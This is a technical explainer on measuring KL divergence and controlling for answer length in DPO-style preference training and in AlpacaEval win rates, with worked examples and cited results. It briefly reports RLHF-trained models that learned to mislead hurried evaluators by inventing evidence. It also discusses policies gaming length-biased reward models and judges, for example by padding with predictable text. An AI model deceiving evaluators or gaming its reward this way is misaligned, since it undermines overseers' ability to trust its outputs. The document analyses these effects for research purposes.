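A judge that favours long answers could explain the result at low KL. A policy can lengthen its answers with little increase in KL, so standard DPO may win extra comparisons early by writing more. A policy with a length penalty has to change in other ways, which may require more KL per win. The decline at high KL needs a different explanation, because it occurs with and without the penalty. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that length exploitation accounts for all over-optimization in DPO.

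The result also differs from the HH training run described above, in which the regularized policy ended with a higher win rate and a lower KL. The difference in datasets may explain this. On TL;DR, Park and colleagues found that the penalty slightly lowered win rates at a fixed $\beta$, though the change was not statistically significant.

### The slope of the log-ratio against length

Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well an answer's length predicts its log-ratio. For each checkpoint they sampled answers $y_i$ from the policy and fitted the regression

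$$\ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x_i)} = \gamma\,|y_i| + \varepsilon_i.$$

Averaging the left side over samples from the policy gives the usual estimate of sequence-level KL. If the errors $\varepsilon_i$ average zero, averaging both sides gives $\mathrm{KL} \approx \gamma \times \text{mean length}$, so the slope $\gamma$ is close to the KL per token.

The errors need not average zero, because the regression has no intercept. Write $\ell_i$ for the log-ratio of answer $i$ and $T_i$ for its length. Least squares then gives

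$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i T_i}{\sum_i T_i^2},$$

which is an average of each answer's own log-ratio per token, $\ell_i/T_i$, weighted by the square of its length. An answer of 300 tokens counts nine times as much as one of 100. If the drift per token is the same throughout, the weighting doesn't matter. If it isn't, $\gamma$ can be quite far from the KL per token.

The table shows this for three invented policies whose response lengths are geometrically distributed with a mean of 300 tokens. The reference model has the same length distribution in the first two rows and a mean of 200 tokens in the third. The last two columns describe the line that a regression with an intercept would fit.

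| How the policy differs from the reference model | KL (nats) | KL divided by mean length | Slope, no intercept | Slope, with intercept | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats at every token | 15.0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 10 nats in the opening, then 0.005 per token | 11.5 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 10 |
| Only the probability of stopping | 0.09 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | −0.41 |

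Regressing each response's KL estimate on its length, with an intercept, distinguishes the three kinds of change. Steady drift gives a line through the origin, and drift in the opening gives a nearly flat line with a large positive intercept. A lower probability of stopping gives a negative intercept, because the less probable end-of-sequence token lowers the estimate for every response, while the other tokens raise it and longer responses have more of them.

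A reward that favours length also makes the log-ratio rise with length. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, an answer's log-ratio is its reward divided by $\beta$, minus a constant for the prompt. If reward rises by 0.005 points per token and $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratio rises by 0.05 nats per token. Park and colleagues' penalty would cancel this rise at $\alpha = 0.005$. In practice the cancellation was incomplete, and length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the log-ratio on answers from the trained policies, with or without the penalty. On the answers in the HH and TL;DR data, length explained little or none of the variance. DPO had therefore learned to favour length mainly among answers unlike those in its training data.

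Rafailov and colleagues plotted this share of explained variance, $R^2$, but not the slopes. $R^2$ was higher for smaller models and for policies with smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity or a limited KL budget relies more on simple features such as length.

The finding for small budgets also has a more mechanical explanation. If the only change to a policy is that its probability of stopping is multiplied by a constant, as in the last row of the table, length explains all of the variance in the log-ratio, even though the KL is under 0.1 nats. As the policy's wording changes too, other sources of variance appear and $R^2$ falls. A high $R^2$ therefore doesn't mean that length contributes many nats.

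$R^2$ is also ambiguous when a regression has no intercept, because some software then measures variance from zero instead of from the mean. If every answer had the same log-ratio regardless of length, and lengths followed a geometric distribution, $R^2$ measured from zero would still be about 50%. Rafailov and colleagues don't state which version they used, so the trends in their plot are more informative than the values.

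### Dividing the DPO reward by length

Besides adding a length penalty, another way to change DPO is to divide each log-ratio by the length of its answer. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small language model, explains that this is done because the log-ratio in standard DPO is a sum over tokens, so the margin between two answers grows with the number of tokens and partly reflects length.

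For example, suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If training raises the log-ratio of every token in both answers by 0.02 nats, the preferred answer gains 6 nats and the rejected one gains 2. The margin grows by 4 nats and the loss falls, even though the policy has not learned to tell good tokens from bad ones. If each answer's log-ratio is divided by its length, both answers gain 0.02 nats per token and the margin stays the same.

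*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) describes two ways to get this effect while keeping the reward on its usual scale. One averages the log-ratio over tokens and multiplies the result by the mean length of the two answers. The other randomly samples the same number of tokens from each answer and sums their log-ratios.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared standard DPO with this length-normalized version, LN-DPO, and with SimPO. SimPO also averages over tokens, but its loss uses only the policy's log-probabilities, with no reference model. The researchers trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one set of preferences about safety and helpfulness and tested it on prompts from another. They ran a grid of settings for each method and scored the answers with a separate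 reward model. The table gives the best run of each method. The LN-DPO and SimPO columns are calculated from the percentage changes they report relative to DPO.

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL (nats) | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| KL divided by mean length | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |

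SimPO is more conservative than DPO by total KL, which is 21% lower, but not by KL per token, which is slightly higher. Its answers are 23% shorter, which is enough to account for the whole reduction in total KL. Ranking the methods by KL per token instead of total KL moves SimPO from second place to last. LN-DPO's total KL is 26% lower than DPO's, and its answers are 16% shorter. On a logarithmic scale, the shorter answers account for a little over half of that reduction in KL, and lower KL per token accounts for the rest.

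Ahrabian and colleagues warn that SimPO could diverge drastically from the starting model because its loss does not use that model. SimPO's total KL was higher than LN-DPO's, and the per-token figures are further evidence that it diverged more. They still recommend SimPO as a starting point, mainly because its results depended less on the exact settings.

The differences in quality are small. The best SimPO run beat the best DPO run 51% of the time and lost 48% of the time. SimPO also had more chances to produce a good run, because it was tuned over 24 combinations of its two settings, while DPO was tuned over five values of $\beta$. When Ahrabian and colleagues looked at the top tenth of runs instead of the single best, DPO had the lowest KL, because many of its runs had hardly learned anything beyond the starting model.

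Length normalization also changes the scale of $\beta$. For a 100-token answer, dividing the log-ratio by length and multiplying by $\beta = 1.5$ is the same as multiplying the undivided log-ratio by 0.015. Most of the best LN-DPO runs had $\beta$ between 1 and 2, equivalent to 0.01 to 0.02 for answers of that length, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues favoured 0.05 for DPO. The best LN-DPO run had less KL than DPO, although a lower effective $\beta$ should allow more. The learning rate and the number of epochs varied too, so $\beta$ alone is a poor guide to how far a policy will move from the reference model.

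Later results on length normalization are mixed. *Limite 1B* uses it with $\beta = 5$. *SimPER* (2025), which introduces another loss that averages over tokens, reports better benchmark results on most tasks with length normalization than without it. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding length normalization to a method that weights tokens unequally significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that normalization weakens the KL constraint and rewards a high average per token instead of a high total.

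Replications that record both KL and length are hard to find in the 2025 and 2026 literature. *SimPER* reports a much lower correlation between answer length and log-probability than for DPO, but log-probability under the policy alone doesn't measure distance from the reference model. The 2024 results also come from small models and short answers, mostly well under 300 tokens. The Qwen3-8B run described earlier produced answers averaging over 2,000 tokens, so it's unclear how well the 2024 results apply to newer models.

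### Why length and KL come apart

KL is proportional to length across policies unless KL per token differs between them. In the runs that Park and colleagues matched on length, KL per token fairly clearly differed because a lower $\beta$ let the policy drift further per token, while the length penalty kept its answers short. KL is a sum over tokens, so it can grow because each term is larger, even when the number of tokens stays the same.

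The DPO and IPO policies of Gui and colleagues are harder to explain. If they really had about the same KL as policies whose answers were half as long, their KL per token must have been about half as large, which could have several causes.

Changing the probability of stopping adds little KL by itself. If lengths are geometrically distributed, doubling the mean adds only 0.31 nats. But this excludes any drift within the extra tokens. At the 0.46 nats per token of Ahrabian and colleagues' DPO run, another 100 tokens would add 46 nats. Length can therefore double with little increase in total KL only if the policy stays close to the reference model in the second half of the answer.

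Length also explains more of the variance in log-ratios than a change in stopping alone could produce. If a policy's log-ratios are roughly normally distributed, their variance is twice the KL, because the inverse of the probability ratio must average 1 over the policy's answers. A policy with a KL of 10 nats would then have a variance of about 20, and length would have to account for 6 to 9 of that to explain 30% to 46%. Doubling the mean of a geometric length distribution contributes only about 1. Unless the KLs that Park and colleagues measured were close to 1 nat, something else must have made log-ratios vary with length, and the obvious candidate is drift that continues through the answer.

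That drift could still be much weaker later in the answer than at the start, as *Shallow Preference Signals* found for a model trained with DPO. In the earlier invented example where most of the drift came in the first 20 tokens, doubling the length raised the KL by only 9%. A change in when the model stops would add little more if that change itself required little KL. A difference of about 10% in KL could easily be missed on a plot, so early drift and a low-KL change in stopping could together produce what Gui and colleagues saw.

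The comparison of DPO variants gives this explanation only limited support. If nearly all the drift came early, shorter answers should have had clearly higher KL per token, but SimPO's KL per token was only 3% higher than DPO's, and LN-DPO's was 12% lower. However, these policies were trained with different losses, so the openings of their answers may have drifted by different amounts, and the averages can't show where in the answer the drift occurred.

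Random error in the KL estimate is unlikely to hide a doubling. If the KL is 10 nats and the variance across answers is 20, an average over 256 answers has a standard error of about 0.3 nats. Differences between prompts would increase the error, but even a standard deviation of 10 nats across answers would give a standard error of only 0.6 nats.

A systematic error is harder to rule out. For example, an estimate that averages log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them would not rise with length when the drift per token is constant. Ahrabian and colleagues summed them, but they sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least probable tokens, so their answers came from a sharper distribution than the policy itself. That may have shifted all three of their KLs, possibly by different proportions.

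Early drift and a systematic error are both still plausible explanations for the similar KLs in the BoNBoN experiments. One could distinguish them by measuring next-token KL at each position, and the share of answers that reach that position, for a DPO policy and a BoNBoN policy with the same win rate. If the DPO policy's later tokens add almost nothing to the KL, the similarity is real. If later tokens add as much as earlier ones, the original estimates must have missed part of the divergence.

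## Per-token KL: how it is estimated and what division by length changes

Gui and colleagues' KL estimates may have missed part of the divergence in longer answers. Researchers can choose among several estimators and more than one way to divide the result by length, and each choice affects how KL appears to change when a method produces longer answers.

### Estimating KL from sampled responses

The simplest estimator is the plain log-ratio from the first section, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. It is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true KL on average. A single log-ratio is negative whenever the reference model assigns the sampled response a higher probability than the policy does, so an average over a few responses can also be negative, although the true KL never is. In the earlier example with two possible answers and a KL of 0.368 nats, one sampled answer gives an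 estimate of 0.588 with probability 0.9 and −1.609 with probability 0.1.

Negative estimates are common only when the KL is small. If log-ratios are roughly normal with variance twice the KL, a single response gives a negative estimate 16% of the time at a KL of 2 nats and 41% of the time at 0.1 nats. The average over 256 responses is very unlikely to be negative, even at 0.1 nats.

John Schulman proposed a variant in 2020 that is never negative:

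$$\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - 1.$$

The two added terms average zero over the policy's responses, so the estimate is still unbiased. In the two-answer example, it gives 0.143 for the first answer and 2.391 for the second, which also average 0.368. Its standard deviation there is 0.67, compared with 0.66 for the plain log-ratio, so it is no more precise in this example.

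A third estimator calculates the next-token KL exactly at each position, using the probabilities that both models assign to every token in the vocabulary instead of only the token that the policy drew. By the chain rule, adding up these values over each response and averaging over responses gives the sequence-level KL. The estimate can't be negative because none of its terms can. Amini and colleagues prove that it is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than the plain log-ratio's. The estimator needs little extra computation, since the models produce these probabilities anyway.

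They compared the three estimators on the DPO-tuned model described earlier, which writes positive film reviews, using 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain log-ratio gave $6.76 \pm 0.16$ nats and the exact sum gave $6.76 \pm 0.11$. The exact sum therefore halved the variance, roughly as sampling twice as many responses would. The non-negative variant gave $6.28 \pm 2.54$.

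The large error arises because Amini and colleagues applied the non-negative variant to whole responses. The ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a whole response is usually close to zero and occasionally enormous, for example when the policy writes a negative review that the reference model would have written often. The ratio averages 1 only because of these rare cases, so if the sample includes none of them, the estimate is about 1 nat too low. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but missing a few rare responses could also explain it.

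Training code usually applies the formula to each token and adds up the results, which is how Shah and colleagues define it. The ratio for a single token is much less extreme than the ratio for a whole response, so the instability in the film-review experiment is weak evidence about how stable the per-token version is.

Tang and Munos also describe an estimator that takes half the squared log-ratio. It is biased, but it had a lower error than the plain log-ratio in their small-sample test. The bias matters more when the estimator is applied to whole responses than to single tokens. If log-ratios are normally distributed, the estimate averages $K + K^2/2$ for a true KL of $K$, which is about 0.051 nats for a token with a KL of 0.05 and 60 nats for a response with a KL of 10.

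### How the error changes with length

Suppose a policy drifts by 0.05 nats at every token, all its responses have the same length, and their log-ratios are roughly normal. With 200-token responses, the KL is 10 nats and the plain log-ratio has a standard deviation of 4.5 nats per response. With 800-token responses, the KL is 40 nats and the standard deviation is 8.9. An average over 256 responses then has a standard error of 0.28 nats at 200 tokens and 0.56 nats at 800. The error doubles in nats but falls from 2.8% to 1.4% of the KL. Longer responses therefore don't make KL comparisons less reliable in relative terms, at least when drift is steady.

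Variation in length adds a larger error. If lengths follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 200 tokens, their standard deviation is also about 200 tokens, which contributes 10 nats to the standard deviation of a single estimate. The randomness of the token draws contributes about 4.5 nats. Computing the next-token KLs exactly removes only the error from the token draws, so here it would reduce the variance by about a sixth. A policy whose answers vary widely in length needs more samples, whichever estimator one uses.

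Exact next-token KLs also take a lot of memory, because vocabularies are large. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) calculates the KL exactly for the $k$ most probable tokens and uses one sampled token to represent the rest, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Merging all the less probable tokens into a single category takes less computation. For a related KL between two versions of a policy, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that merging lowers the KL by exactly the divergence within the merged category. This error adds up over a response, so a shortfall of 0.002 nats per token, for example, amounts to 0.4 nats over 200 tokens and 2 nats over 1,000.

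### Responses cut off at a token limit

Most experiments limit the number of tokens in a response. An estimate that stops after $N$ tokens measures the KL between the two models' distributions over the first $N$ tokens. This is the correct KL for a policy deployed with the same limit. It underestimates the KL for full responses if the models still differ after token $N$, because the missing terms can't be negative.

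A length limit can also hide part of the difference in length between two policies. Suppose both policies drift by 0.05 nats per token and have geometric lengths with means of 200 and 400 tokens. Their KLs are 10 and 20 nats. With a limit of 512 tokens, their mean lengths fall to about 185 and 289, and their KLs to 9.2 and 14.4 nats. The second policy's KL is then 57% higher than the first's, instead of 100% higher.

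Per-token KL and total KL can move in opposite directions when response length changes. Suppose a policy drifts by 0.5 nats at each of the first 20 tokens and by 0.005 nats at each later token, and always writes 800 tokens. Its total KL is 13.9 nats, or 0.017 per token. Cutting its responses at 400 tokens lowers the total to 11.9 nats but raises the per-token KL to 0.030, because the removed tokens had little drift.

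Responses truncated at the length limit have no end-of-sequence token. If the code appends one before scoring them, it adds a log-ratio for a token the policy didn't generate. For example, if the policy gives that token a probability of 0.002 and the reference model gives it 0.02, each truncated response lowers the total by 2.3 nats before averaging. This error would be largest for the method that writes the longest answers.

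### Dividing totals or averaging ratios

Two common methods convert sequence-level KL to KL per token. The first divides the total KL of all responses by the total number of tokens, and the second divides each response's KL by its own length and averages the ratios. Suppose two responses have 100 and 400 tokens and an estimated KL of 20 nats each. The first method gives $40/500 = 0.08$ nats per token, and the second gives $(0.2 + 0.05)/2 = 0.125$.

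Dividing total KL by total tokens weights every token equally, while averaging the per-response ratios weights every response equally. The regression slope in the previous section weights each response's ratio by the square of its length and gives 0.059 for the same two responses. Values reported as "KL per token" could therefore differ by a factor of two on identical data.

Only the first method lets one recover the sequence-level KL by multiplying by the mean length. Here the mean length is 250 tokens, and $0.08 \times 250 = 20$ nats, the correct value. Multiplying the average ratio by 250 gives 31.25 nats.

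The average ratio also depends on how much lengths vary. For the policy that drifts mainly in its first 20 tokens, both methods give 0.045 nats per token if all responses have 250 tokens. If half have 100 tokens and half have 400, dividing the totals still gives 0.045, but the average ratio rises to 0.067. Training that made some answers shorter and others longer would therefore seem to increase the drift per token by half, even if the drift at each position stayed the same.

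Very short answers have an especially strong effect when each response's log-ratio is divided by its length and the results are averaged. A two-token reply with a log-ratio of 3 nats contributes 1.5 nats per token, and it gets the same weight as a 1,000-token answer. This average makes sense when every response matters equally, but dividing the total log-ratio by the total number of tokens is better for measuring how much the policy changes a typical token.

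### What a reported KL refers to

The label "KL" in a training log can mean either a sum over each response or an average over tokens. Ahrabian and colleagues' best DPO run would appear as 55 if the log reports the sum and 0.46 if it reports the average. The safest check is to recompute the value by hand from a few saved responses.

The KL penalty also depends on the training library's settings. Shah and colleagues list the options for three popular libraries, VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. In each, the user can choose the KL estimator and whether the penalty goes into the reward or directly into the loss. Reporting only the library and $\beta$ therefore doesn't fully specify a run's KL penalty.

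Some papers also measure KL from a model other than the reference model, which is the model before alignment training. Zhang and Ba use a running average of the policy's own recent weights, so the comparison model changes during training. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) measures a small model's KL from a larger teacher model. Zhang uses the KL between the version of the policy that generated the training data and the version now being updated. None of these values is comparable to KL from the reference model.

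Per-token KL is also hard to compare across model families, because their tokenizers divide text differently. Suppose two pairs of models each have a KL of 10 nats over 1,000 bytes of text. If the first pair's tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and the second's averages 2.5, the first pair has a KL of 0.04 nats per token and the second 0.025. Both pairs have a KL of 0.01 nats per byte.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* divides KL by text length in bytes when it compares models with different tokenizers. It estimates KL from how much the difference between two models' log-likelihoods varies across 10,000 fixed texts, which average 972 bytes. Between Llama 3 8B and a DPO-tuned version of it, this gives 67.8 nats per text, or 0.1 bits per byte. The texts come from a training corpus, so the result doesn't measure how far the models diverge on their own answers.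 Byte length also depends on the language, since UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Thai one.

### What division by length repairs and breaks

If drift is constant across a response, dividing by length removes the effect of length completely. The table shows per-token KL for the three invented policies whose total KLs appeared earlier. The third policy's reference model again has a mean response length of 200 tokens.

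| How the policy differs from the reference model | 200 tokens | 300 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats at every token | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 nats at each of the first 20 tokens, 0.005 afterwards | 0.055 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| Only the probability of stopping | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |

In the first row, after dividing by length, a method that writes 400-token answers no longer appears to have changed the model twice as much as one that writes 200-token answers. In the second row, dividing by length introduces an error, because the total KL rises by only 9% between 200 and 400 tokens and the per-token KL therefore falls by almost half.

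In the extreme case, an answer becomes longer without any change to its existing content. Suppose a 100-token answer has a KL of 10 nats, or 0.1 per token. The policy then adds 100 tokens to which both models assign the same probabilities, such as a standard closing paragraph that the reference model would also have written at that point. The total is still 10 nats, because the policy differs from the reference model as much as before on the first 100 tokens, but the per-token KL halves to 0.05.

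This dilution is a serious problem when the reward model favours length. Suppose the closing paragraph raises the proxy reward from 1.0 to 1.6. The policy moves straight up on a plot of reward against sequence-level KL, but up and to the left on a plot against per-token KL, so padding appears to both improve the reward and reduce the drift. A limit on per-token KL could encourage padding, because a policy that exceeds the limit could get back under it by adding predictable text.

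The effect is plausible in real models. The Qwen Pilot Team found that models trained by reinforcement learning barely diverged from their base model at most positions. Adding more such positions lowers the average per-token KL without changing the few tokens where the models differ.

Conversely, when a method removes predictable text, its per-token KL rises even if the remaining content is unchanged. This could explain why SimPO had a slightly higher per-token KL than DPO in Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments. DPO's answers had 27 more tokens and 11.4 more nats of KL than SimPO's, or about 0.42 nats per additional token, close to DPO's overall average of 0.46. If the additional text had been mostly predictable, that figure would have been much closer to zero. This comparison is rough because the two policies came from different losses, but dilution probably explains little of the difference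 in per-token KL.

Per-token KL is also misleading for best-of-n, because the total doesn't depend on length.

The KL over a fixed number of opening tokens can reveal dilution. In the example with the closing paragraph, the KL over the first 100 tokens is 10 nats both before and after the addition. This measure leaves out any drift after the cutoff, so it can't replace the total KL.

### Length normalization in SamPO

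SamPO, the token-sampling method from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, applies the same idea to the DPO loss. It samples tokens from the longer answer to match the length of the shorter one, so if the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, each contributes 100 token log-ratios.

To show that length affects DPO, the paper selected two sets of 27,000 preference pairs from the same dataset. The preferred answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before this training, 51.0 after DPO on the first set, and 40.6 after DPO on the second. Using SamPO on the second set prevented the drop but left the average at 49.7, no higher than the starting model's.

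The paper also tested the version that averages log-ratios instead of sampling them. The table gives the results on the full dataset. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers from another model.

| | Starting model | DPO | SamPO | Averaged log-ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 262 | 372 | 339 | 283 |
| Average of five benchmarks | 49.7 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 52.4 |
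| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 5.1% | 10.7% | 11.8% | 9.2% |

Averaging kept answers much closer to their original length, but SamPO scored higher. The three methods rank in the same order on a length-corrected win rate. The paper's explanation is that averaging removes useful variation between tokens, but the two versions also differ in scale. Averaged over many random samples, SamPO's sum equals the average log-ratio times the length of the shorter answer, while the averaging version multiplies by the mean length of the two answers. For a pair with 300 and 100 tokens, the factors are 100 and 200. SamPO therefore behaves as if $\beta$ were lower for pairs of very unequal length, which may account for part of its advantage.

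Removing length from the loss doesn't guarantee shorter answers. On HH dialogues, a smaller model wrote 113 tokens on average after SamPO and 250 after DPO. On TL;DR summaries, SamPO's outputs were longer, at 70 tokens versus 54 for DPO. SamPO had the higher win rate against the starting model in both cases.

The paper calls the log-ratio of each answer its sequence-level KL. But these answers come from a fixed dataset, and KL from the reference model is the average log-ratio over answers that the policy itself generates. A policy can have balanced log-ratios on the dataset and still drift far from the reference model in the answers it generates. The "down-sampled KL" in the title therefore describes a change to the training signal and doesn't measure the trained policy's KL from the reference model.

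### Summed and averaged penalties

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty that sums over tokens also penalizes length. If a policy diverges from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token and $\beta = 0.04$, each extra token adds 0.002 to the penalty, and 100 extra tokens add 0.2. A longer response increases the penalized reward only if it raises the original reward by more than the added penalty.

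Dividing each response's KL by its length removes this length penalty. The same policy now receives a penalty of $0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.002$ points per response, regardless of length. Matching the summed penalty on 200-token responses requires $\beta = 8$, and the two penalties then agree only at that length. At 400 tokens, the summed penalty is 0.8 points and the averaged one is still 0.4.

An averaged KL penalty affects length differently depending on whether it is subtracted from the reward or added to the loss. If it is subtracted from the reward, the policy can increase its reward by adding predictable tokens, which lower the average. If it is added to the loss and the program differentiates only the next-token KLs, the length of each sampled response is treated as fixed, so this direct incentive disappears. A token in a 400-token response then gets a quarter of the penalty weight of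 a token in a 100-token response, so long responses can drift further from the reference model.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* uses an averaged KL penalty, which divides the summed KL by each response's length, including the end-of-sequence token. Its reward also has a separate, bounded penalty to discourage runaway length, which the averaged KL term would not do by itself.

Shah and colleagues instead divide the whole training objective by the number of tokens in the batch, which gives tokens in long and short responses the same weight. This scales the reward and the KL penalty equally, so it changes the size of the update but not the balance between the two.

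### Why equal β is not an equal budget

Two penalties can both sum over tokens and still treat length differently. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of the sampled token at position $t$. The gradient of sequence-level KL is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\ell_s\Big)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The inner sum covers the current token and all later ones. Zhang and Ba show that if a program differentiates each next-token KL separately, the inner sum is reduced to $\ell_t$, dropping the later terms. Tang and Munos identified this omission.

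A later penalty that is the same whichever token the model picks does not affect the average gradient. The two penalties therefore differ most where the choice of token changes the later KL, such as in the decision to stop. Suppose a response could end now or continue for another 100 tokens at 0.05 nats each. With $\beta = 0.04$, the sequence-level penalty gives stopping a 0.2-point advantage that the token-level penalty does not, apart from any KL from the decision itself.

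The choice of estimator can change the penalty even more. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four combinations of estimator and placement, using $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Both estimators give unbiased estimates of KL, but only one of the four combinations gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of sequence-level KL.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
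|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio, in the reward | Correct for sequence-level KL | Stable |
| Plain log-ratio, in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| Non-negative variant, in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| Non-negative variant, in the loss | Reduces the KL in the opposite direction, token by token | Stable |

In the second row, $\beta$ adds some noise to the gradient but does not change its expected value, so a run with $\beta = 0.3$ has the same average update as one without a KL penalty. When these runs were stable, they did about as well as runs without a penalty.

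Researchers disagree about which penalty is best. Shah and colleagues recommend the plain log-ratio in the reward. With Qwen2.5-7B and $\beta = 0.05$, it outperformed the non-negative variant in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science tests. Zhang and Ba recommend a token-level penalty for reasoning models, which have long responses and reliable rewards. They argue that penalizing each token for all later divergence doesn't help there. With their full method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 50.8% with GRPO.

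These results don't directly contradict each other. The token-level penalty that did worse in the first study produces the gradient of the opposite-direction KL. Zhang and Ba corrected the gradient but also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average, so their overall gain doesn't isolate the effect of choosing between token-level and sequence-level KL.

A change that only reduces noise in the penalty's gradient can alter a reward-against-KL curve. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain log-ratio gradient and 18 with a gradient based on exact next-token KLs, using the same algorithm and values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The exact version produced 76% of the points on the combined frontier, and 95% of those below 5 nats. Both versions had the same objective, so a reader who saw only the frontiers could easily mistake better gradient estimation for a better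 alignment method.

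## Comparing answer quality with length held fixed

Better KL estimates correct only the horizontal axis of a reward-against-KL plot. Length also affects the vertical axis, even when it shows a win rate instead of the proxy reward, because human and model judges tend to choose longer answers.

### Why judges prefer longer answers

A longer answer is more likely to include what the judge is looking for. It also takes longer to check, so a judge in a hurry may give credit for wrong details. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead evaluators who had little time, for example by inventing evidence.

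Large collections of human votes show a preference for longer answers. Findeis and colleagues had a language model apply a rule favouring the longer answer to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The rule matched 57% of the users' choices. Language models used as judges also favour length, though not in quite the same way as people.

Some of the preference for longer answers is justified. In the rubric-based training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges who did not see the rubric rated the trained model more than a point higher than its base model for completeness, on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single run, but it shows that longer answers can score higher on one criterion and lower on others, so the win rate depends on how much weight the judge gives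 to completeness.

### The regression in length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what users asked an early chat model. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the win rate. The benchmark's designers randomized the order of the answers but did not control for length, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data the designers analysed. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could improve their model's position by making its answers wordier.

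Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They describe the judge's preference with a logistic regression. For a tested model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the probability that $m$ wins is

$$\sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Bigg),$$

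where $|y_m|$ and $|y_b|$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference across prompts. The model term is the same for every prompt. The length term uses the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at −1 and 1, so each additional token matters less as the difference grows. In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline.

The calculation has three steps. Dubois and colleagues first estimate $\gamma_x$ for every prompt from all the models on the leaderboard, more than 120 at the time. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each tested model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the existing scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero, predict the judge's preference on each prompt and average the predictions:

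$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big].$$

As with an ordinary win rate, the result is 50% when a model is compared with itself, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%. Most ways of dividing a win rate by length lose these properties.

Suppose a tuned model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half the prompts, and it wins 50% of those comparisons. On the other half, its answers are 100 tokens longer and it wins 70%, so its raw win rate is 60%. The standard deviation of the length difference is 50 tokens, so the hyperbolic tangent is 0 on the first half and $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ on the second. Without the prompt term, the best fit has a model term of 0 and a length coefficient of 0.88. The length-controlled win rate is therefore 50%, and the regression attributes the model's entire advantage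 to length.

### Tests with concise and verbose prompts

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told the same models to answer either with as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table gives the win rates, in percent, for four of the six models.

| | Raw: verbose | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Controlled: verbose | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
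|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |

On average, the standard deviation across the three prompts fell from about 25% of the win rate to 10%. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but much less well for Claude 2.1, whose win rate still varied by 12 points, down from 15. After the correction, Claude 2.1 was five points behind the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with the standard prompt, but telling Claude to be verbose was enough to close that gap.

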